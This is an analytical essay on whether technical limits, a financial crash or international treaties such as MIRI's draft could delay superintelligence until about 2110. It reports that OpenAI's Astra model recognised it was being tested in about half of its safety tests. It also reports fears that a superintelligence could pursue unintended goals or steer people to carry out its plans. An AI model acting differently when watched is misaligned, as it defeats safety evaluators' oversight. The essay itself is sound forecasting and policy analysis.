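A slowdown in AI would delay superintelligence much less than a stall. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at today's pace. At half the pace it would be ten years away, and only at a tenth of the pace would it be fifty. The rule is simple division:

wait = years at today's pace / fraction of that pace that remains

At the present pace of AI progress, superintelligence might be five years away. If large-scale space settlement takes until 2110, it would come first only if those five years of progress took at least 84. The pace would have to fall below 6 per cent of its present level and stay there. If superintelligence is instead 25 years away, a much milder slowdown would be enough.

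| Distance at today's pace | Half the pace | A quarter of the pace | A tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2036 | 2046 | 2076 |
| 10 years | 2046 | 2066 | 2126 |
| 25 years | 2076 | 2126 | 2276 |

If superintelligence is already forecast to arrive late, a severe slowdown in AI progress would put large-scale space settlement first, even if progress never stopped. But many people who expect superintelligence to take 25 years already assume that progress will slow, so adjusting their estimate for a slowdown counts it twice.

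### Computing power and the pace of progress

Most of the proposed limits would slow AI by slowing the growth of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much that would matter. In their model, Y is an AI system's time horizon, K is the computing power its developer uses for training and experiments, and c is a constant:

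growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of K

Time horizons grow because developers train AI models with more computing power and find better algorithms. The model assumes that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, for experiments. So if computing power grows half as fast, both sources of progress slow down and time horizons grow half as fast too.

They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, with some flattening among the largest models. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. Under this slowdown, AI would reach 50 per cent success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 per cent success would be delayed by seven years.

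A real stall would require computing power to stop growing altogether. Algorithms would still improve, but the paper's equations allow for this progress to slow as ideas get harder to find. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. Under one illustrative setting, it would be only about 63 times today's level after fifty years. Time horizons in the model rise with roughly the square root of efficiency, so a 16-hour horizon would grow only about eightfold in that time, to three working weeks.

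The model deliberately leaves out AI that does research. It treats computing power as the only bottleneck, so a million extra AI researchers would make no difference in it. METR's tentative finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests the model is too pessimistic about AI progress.

### Electricity and chips

Power shortages and higher borrowing costs have already made data centres slower and more expensive to build, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Local opposition could do more damage. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS estimate pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per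 cent of the data-centre capacity expected to be added in the United States in 2028.

Losing 30 per cent of a year's additions would set developers back by less than about four months. Computing power has been growing about as fast as time horizons, more than tripling every year, and at that rate even having 30 per cent less computing power in total would delay them by only about four months.

Electricity is a longer-term limit and is harder to avoid. The largest AI sites now draw about a gigawatt, and the power needed for the biggest training runs has roughly doubled every year. At that rate, a single run would need about 512 gigawatts by the mid-2030s, more than the roughly 480 gigawatts the United States uses on average today. Growth in training compute has to slow before then, unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

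The supply of chips could also limit AI progress. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply. Replacing the factories would take years, but probably not fifty, because the knowledge is spread across thousands of engineers and suppliers in several countries, and TSMC already has a plant in Arizona.

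Vinding makes a more general version of the argument in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He writes that even if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, the production of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. He borrows Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which has long used computers to design faster chips, which make better computers for designing the next ones, without experiencing runaway growth.

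This is a good argument against expecting everything to happen in a few months, but Intel is a poor example of a stall. At the pace of Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip grows about a millionfold in forty years. A feedback loop can produce a great deal of progress before 2110 without ever becoming explosive.

### Training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, updated in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the stock.

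Developers can reuse the same text a few times with little loss, and models can write new text for training. Training a model repeatedly on only its own output makes it worse, but mixing in human text largely avoids the problem.

The more important reply is that some kinds of learning need no human text. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it could beat the best existing programs. Vinding cautions that this works only where feedback is easy to get, and that AlphaZero ran on hardware that had taken decades to develop.

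Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics works in much the same way, so a shortage of data is unlikely to stop AI from improving at programming. The shortage could hold back improvement in the judgement that METR found lacking, because there are few written records of how good researchers choose what to work on.

### The cost of running a model

AI might also become too expensive to use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculates a model's hourly cost on tasks as long as its time horizon by dividing the cost of one attempt by the hours a person would need. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, which took people about an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. Each attempt therefore cost $525, and each success about $1,050. On METR's data, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour, or $180 for a task of that length.

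Models were much cheaper on easier work. GPT-5, for example, cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflects lavish spending and that everyday use will fall further behind it. He noted that the chart covered few models, and he suspected that the OpenAI costs were several times too high.

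In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the price of a given ability falls quickly after the ability first appears. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 could do the same with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell to roughly a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, costs fall five- to tenfold a year.

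If an AI costs R times as much as a person and its price falls by a factor of f each year, it becomes competitive after this many years:

delay = log R / log f

If prices fell fivefold each year, o3's $350 an hour would drop to $120 in about eight months. An AI that cost a hundred times as much as a person would match the person's cost in just under three years. Epoch AI warns that the fall might slow, and that small, cheap models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If prices fell by only 35 per cent a year, the hundredfold gap would still close in about eleven years.

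Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a ten-hour task takes more computing than a one-hour task, just as it takes more of an engineer's time. Rising AI costs are a problem only if they rise relative to the cost of having a human do the same task.

Ord also argues that increasing the computing used for reinforcement learning improves a model less than the same increase at the time of use. In a chart that OpenAI published, 100 times as much computing at the time of use raised a model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Matching the first gain with training alone would therefore take about 100 squared, or 10,000, times as much computing. Epoch AI finds the comparison interesting but puts little weight on it, because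 OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis and better algorithms can make the training curve much steeper.

Ord's argument is a good reason to expect a delay between the first superintelligence and its widespread use, but a weak reason to expect that superintelligence will never be built. A system that cost $10,000 an hour would cost $88 million a year to run continuously, which any large technology company could afford.

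### Money

The companies that build data centres can no longer pay for them out of what they earn. Five technology giants are set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). In the first nine months of the year, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments and generated $542.9 billion in cash (Financial Express, *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, 2026). This was the first time since 2011 that they spent more than they generated.

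Revenue from AI is far smaller than the five big companies' capital spending. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and OpenAI about $10 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. In their latest quarter, the five companies spent $230 billion on property and equipment, more than eight times the two developers' combined revenue. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers.

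Among the developers, Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and OpenAI around $750 billion. Together that is about fifteen years of their combined revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in one quarter, so it could grow enough to meet its commitments, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it also returned to an operating loss. OpenAI's position looks riskier because its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion between September and the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its own target (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)).

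The Nasdaq fell 10 per cent in one week of November, its steepest weekly drop since 2020 (Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026)). By 25 November the main index of chip stocks was 43 per cent below its June peak, and bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, yielded almost 18 per cent (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026)). A yield that high means lenders see a serious risk of not being repaid. AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) quotes a warning from the European Central Bank that AI companies' investments in one another make their debts harder to judge.

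A crash could therefore cut spending sharply, but only a very unusual cut would stall AI progress. If computing power more than triples every year, a one-off halving would set it back about seven months. If spending stopped growing for good, chips would still improve. If each dollar bought 35 per cent more computing every year, AI would advance at about a quarter of its present pace in Whitfill and colleagues' model, so progress that would now take five years would take about twenty.

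Spending would have to shrink by about 17 per cent every year to bring the pace down to a tenth. After fifty years, the five giants' spending would have fallen from $828 billion to about $100 million. The calculation overstates AI progress in one respect, because chipmakers would improve their products more slowly if sales collapsed.

A collapse in AI investment would more likely resemble the telecommunications crash around 2001. Companies borrowed heavily to lay cables and many went bankrupt, but demand later caught up with the networks they had built. The Nasdaq took fifteen years to regain its March 2000 peak, but in that time the number of internet users rose from about 400 million to 3 billion. Chips wear out faster than cables, so a bankrupt data centre would lose its value sooner, though a buyer would still get the building and its power connection.

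So far customers have not lost interest. Of 180 technology executives at large American companies who answered a survey over the summer, none planned to cut their AI budgets, though they answered before the crash and may have changed their plans. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one of the largest data-centre owners to announce a cut within six months. They may be right, even though shares have partly recovered since the crash, with Anthropic's trading 45 per cent above their listing price in early December. Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) also anticipates cooler investment next year. But SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, more than three times this year's total, according to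 Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

### Whether the present method can reach general intelligence

A shortage of power or money probably would not stall AI progress for half a century. The most plausible cause of such a long stall would be a flaw in the current method of building AI. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are the best-known people to argue that it has one.

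LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build a different kind of AI. He argues that text is too narrow a source for language models to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. In those hours the child has been learning how objects and people behave, much of which text describes badly or leaves out.

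LeCun thinks an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so that the machine can compare plans before it acts. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design that would predict the important features of what happens next and ignore details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Meta tested a version called V-JEPA 2 in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had not seen.

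Earlier versions of his case have aged badly. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots answered such questions correctly. He also argued that errors must accumulate. If a model has a chance e of a fatal mistake at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

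P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each token and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would get a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now write much longer chains of reasoning and often reach the right answer, because they can notice and correct mistakes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle familiar problems well but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as a calculator does. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) argued that making networks larger would not fix their unreliability. GPT-4 came out a year later and correctly answered many of the examples that he and other critics had used to show earlier models failing.

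He found stronger support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. Solving it with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs but failed at around eight or ten, although the same method works for any number. Critics replied that models hit their output limits when they had to list thousands of moves, and that they could write a program to solve the puzzle when asked.

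Marcus can fairly say that writing a program is a symbolic method, so the reply partly supports his point. But even if AI needs both networks and symbols, developers have already started to combine them, which makes his point a weaker reason to expect progress to stall.

His complaint about reliability is harder to answer. METR's 50 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. If success falls with task length at the rate METR's formula gives when β is 1, its 99 per cent horizon would be about 10 minutes. Few people would let a system that unreliable run a life-support plant. But if horizons at every success rate lengthen by the same factor as models improve, the 99 per cent horizon would reach a working day after fewer than six doublings, which would take about two years at four months each.

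Neither critic rules out machines with human-level intelligence. LeCun is trying to build one, and Marcus has spent years describing how one might work. If they are right, today's companies have spent a great deal of money on the wrong design, but there will be far more chips and engineers available to try the right one. A missing idea could take fifty years to find, but several well-funded groups are already looking for it.

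### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving and may eventually matter as much as electricity. But they expect its effects to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products and then reorganise their work around them.

Electricity is the main example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. At first, factories replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and trained workers to use them. Safety adds further delay. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs just because it did well on an exam, since a mistake could kill someone.

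Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people became able to control their surroundings mostly through tools and institutions, and that AI gives people better tools. They therefore expect people to spend a growing share of their working time specifying what AI should do and checking the results. They think audits, access limits and ordinary security can keep even very capable AI under control.

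If they are right about control, a million people could build and govern towns in space even if AI progress never stalled. Slow adoption alone would not be enough for settlement to come first. If AGI arrived in 2050 and took forty years to spread, as electricity did, it would be everywhere by 2090, two decades before the more plausible date for large-scale settlement.

AI adoption might also be faster in space than on Earth. Factory owners were slow to benefit from electricity because they already had buildings, machines and habits suited to steam. A Martian town would have none of these, and each human worker would be extremely expensive to transport and keep alive, so settlers would have good reason to design the town around AI from the start. Life support is an exception, because a careful town would test any new system for years before relying on it for air.

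Evidence about AI adoption is mixed. The number of customers that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. That is very fast growth, but a company can buy a lot of AI before changing how it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also limited their claim. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Their theory is a good guide to the next ten or twenty years of AI but a much less reliable one to 2110.

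### Why robots are behind

Robotics has improved quickly in some ways. At a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes, and most robots did not finish. A year later the fastest robot took about 50 minutes, less than the human world record.

Useful work is harder for humanoid robots than running. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months loading metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina and had handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. This was real factory work, but it was a single job at a fixed station, and a full-time employee would have worked more hours in that time.

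Turning a demonstration into a dependable product can take many years. A driverless car from Stanford crossed 132 miles of desert in 2005, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix. A space settlement would need machines that can weld, do plumbing and repair one another, and each of those skills may need long testing of its own.

A shortage of data is one reason AI progress could stop. In late 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours of data from robots handling objects, an unusually large amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person around 750 million hours to read. An hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of handling objects, but the text represents nearly 3,000 times as many hours.

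This lag in robotics would delay settlement far more than it would delay superintelligence. A system could exceed the best humans at science, strategy and persuasion without being able to fold a shirt. Without good robots, it would depend on people for physical work, but those people could end up carrying out its plans rather than their own.

### Winters, supersonic airliners and reactors

AI has lost much of its funding twice before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had not produced the promised results, and Britain cut most of its funding. The American defence research agency, DARPA, also reduced its support, and the first "AI winter" lasted from about 1974 to 1980.

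The second slump in AI funding began in 1987. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and special computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. Ordinary workstations also became good enough to replace the special computers. A market worth about half a billion dollars collapsed within a year. Funding recovered in the early 1990s.

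Research continued through both AI winters. LeCun built his first networks for reading handwritten digits in 1989, in the middle of the second winter, and later networks based on them helped start the present boom. If the next winter lasts about as long as those two did, it will end in the 2030s, before the earliest plausible date for large-scale space settlement.

Other technologies have stopped for much longer. Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Human flights to the Moon stopped for even longer after Apollo. Both technologies had already worked, so early success does not guarantee that a technology will spread.

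Only two airlines flew Concorde, with seven aircraft each, and its tickets never became cheap. Many countries banned it from flying supersonically over land, and an ordinary jet could make the same journey in a few more hours. Apollo had one customer, the United States government. AI has thousands of large customers and several competing developers in more than one country, and the price of the same ability falls severalfold a year. On these measures, AI is much more like the internet than like Concorde or Apollo.

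Nuclear power is a more troubling comparison because it was also a large, international industry with many customers. The world's reactors generated about as much electricity in 2024 as they had in 2006. Reactors became more expensive to build in the West, local people objected, and gas and later solar power could supply the same electricity. Opposition to data centres already resembles early opposition to reactors, and in November American voters backed many local measures to restrict data centres.

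But nuclear power did not stall in China, which went from about ten reactors to more than fifty over the same period. Electricity buyers also lost little by choosing gas over nuclear power, since the electricity is the same, whereas a company that gives up AI has to pay people to do the work and may lose customers to competitors that still use it.

A reasonable guess is that technical and economic obstacles alone have about a 10 per cent chance of delaying superintelligence until 2110. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 20 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive this century, but their figure also includes bans and catastrophes, and their definition of AGI is strict. Most of the 10 per cent comes from the possibility that LeCun or Marcus is right that AI is missing an idea and that nobody finds it for several generations, and hardly any comes from the possibility of a stock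 market crash.

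## Whether governments or companies could halt AI for decades

Even if nothing else stops AI, people could decide to stop it. Governments might ban anything close to superintelligence while letting construction robots improve. But for large-scale space settlement to come first, a deliberate halt, like any other stall, would have to last until about 2055 on the fastest settlement schedule and until about 2110 on the more plausible one.

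All the countries that make or host advanced chips would have to agree to a halt. They would need ways to check one another's training runs and to stop anyone outside the agreement, and later governments would have to keep it in force. The 84 years to 2110 cover 21 American presidential terms. If each administration had a 97 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all 21 kept it would be only about 53 per cent, and China would have to keep it too.

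### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for governments to sign in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and fear that a superintelligence would pursue goals its makers never intended and drive humanity extinct. Both their agreement and an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrow from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

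The United States and China would lead the MIRI agreement. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China roughly 15 per cent. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

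The agreement would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

To train a new model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would first have to hand over its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

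The agreement would also control chips. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s can complete a 10²² FLOP training run in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so secretly training a banned model on a cluster just under the limit would be slow.

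Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that finding smaller ones would depend on police, sales records and whistleblowers. Anthropic is less optimistic. In June 2026 it called for the option of a verified worldwide pause, but warned that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo (Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026)).

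Members would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt their AI work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and air strikes. Such threats might work against a small country, but hardly against a nuclear power. The agreement therefore depends on the United States and China both continuing to want it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither wants it yet.

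A newer proposal relies less on inspectors. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that factories stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. As the old chips went out of use, the world would gradually lose the ability to train a frontier model. Two of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explain the idea in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

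This "hardwired pause" takes advantage of how few companies can make advanced chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the crucial chipmaking machines, depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the researchers write that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A ten-year pause would end in the late 2030s, when Mars might have a few hundred inhabitants at best.

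### Why a ban gets harder to hold

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use a figure of a threefold fall each year. After t years, the computing power needed is:

C(t) = C(0) / 3ᵗ

After ten years, the compute needed to train a given model has fallen about 59,000-fold. A model that would take two years to train on 16 H100s today would then take 18 minutes on the same chips.

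The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which makes a large difference over a decade. Suppose a dangerous AI would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, a thousand times the treaty's limit. The last column shows how long it would be until someone could train it within the limit.

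| Computing power needed halves every | Fall in one year | Fall in ten years | Time until a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8-fold | 340-fold | 12 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 20,000-fold | 7 years |
| 7.6 months (MIRI's figure) | 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 6 years |
| 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 110 million-fold | 4 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limit would fail in the late 2030s. An international agency could keep lowering it, as Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), but inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually people's home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

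For this reason, the MIRI draft also bans research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the same MIRI team, adds that governments might have to ban work that would defeat the inspections, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do frontier research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations.

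A research ban wouldn't have to stop progress completely. If dangerous AI initially needs a thousand times the computing power that the limit allows, the limit holds until 2055 as long as efficiency improves by less than 27 per cent a year, and until 2110 if it improves by less than 9 per cent a year. The current rate is roughly 200 per cent a year.

Capping computing power might by itself do much to slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations whose benefits grow with computing power: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Without ever larger training runs, such discoveries would help much less. In Whitfill and colleagues' illustrative case, where computing power stops growing, efficiency improves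 only 63-fold in fifty years, so a thousandfold margin would not be used up in that time.

A ban lasting several decades is therefore technically conceivable. The remaining danger is a different kind of AI that needs little computing power, which governments could not detect by counting chips. A researcher with a laptop and old textbooks might discover it in 2060, long after governments had stopped monitoring researchers closely.

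### Pauses and calls for pauses in 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026, and many people called on governments to act. Hardly any of the proposed measures would last nearly as long as large-scale space settlement would take.

| Pause or proposal | Length | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds its largest training run, summer | A few weeks | Tighter security and more safety tests |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run, November | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
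| Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build the next | About 60 to 90 days, possibly longer | Slower self-improvement |
| Amodei's request in September | An extra year or two | Time for safety work to catch up |
| Hardwired pause, proposed in October | About ten years | No new frontier models |

OpenAI stopped because its Astra model turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that in about half of the safety tests that followed, Astra could tell it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A company that waits risks losing customers, investors and staff to rivals that keep going.

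In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal to governments in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reply that governments should prepare now but slow development only if automated research crosses a danger threshold. They are not sure that even this would do more good than harm.

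On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next large training run from November to January, or longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. A six-week delay is about 1/730 of the time until 2110, but he called it a substantial concession because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

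Outsiders cannot confirm that the delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects more broadly that a company that races to set a good example also pushes its rivals to race.

OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei within hours. They proposed limiting how far a superintelligence could surpass humans and raising that limit as safety methods improved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They also said they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control. Their plan would still lead to superintelligence, in stages, if safety methods kept improving.

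Senator Bernie Sanders and others went much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban would be long enough, but a later Congress could repeal it, and an American law could not stop Chinese developers.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. At the end of September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. The two governments did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold more talks in November (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

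When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. According to the American treasury secretary, the leaders did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That agreement could prevent an accident, but it doesn't require either government to stop training AI.

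Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Even their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Governments that renew a tariff agreement a few months at a time are far from agreeing to halt AI for most of a century.

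### How long other bans have lasted

Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties to show that rivals can accept numerical limits and let each other inspect sensitive sites. The treaties also give some idea of how long such promises last.

| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States left to build missile defences |
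| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | It expired |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970–present | 56 | Still in force |

Of the treaties that ended, two would have only just lasted until 2055 if they had begun today, and none would have come close to lasting until 2110. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, is the best precedent for a long agreement. Many more countries would probably have nuclear weapons without it.

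The Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which it allowed five members to keep, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if anyone anywhere built one. By that standard, the treaty failed in 1974, four years after it took effect, when India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device. Pakistan and North Korea followed, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

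Governments can also secretly violate a treaty on an enormous scale. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, which is a good argument for the elaborate ones in the MIRI draft.

A disaster can turn voters against a technology, as happened with civil nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany decided to speed up its exit after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last three reactors in 2023. Those decisions outlasted several governments, but they didn't bind other countries, and China kept building reactors. In 2025, Italy's government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back.

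Human cloning is a more encouraging precedent for a long halt. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and dozens of countries soon outlawed the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since Dolly, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017.

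Human cloning is a poor comparison because few people want a cloned child and having one gives a country no advantage over its rivals, whereas AI already earns billions of dollars and helps armies. Someone may try a forbidden experiment even if its appeal is modest. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, in defiance of a broad scientific consensus, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. He was punished only after the twins were born, and punishing the developers of a superintelligence would likewise come too late to prevent its creation.

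Scientists have also paused their own research. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules so that the work could resume. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the meeting with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but notes that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint. Amodei wants a similar pause to make further progress safer, and such a pause would end quickly if it succeeded.

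### What could make a long halt possible

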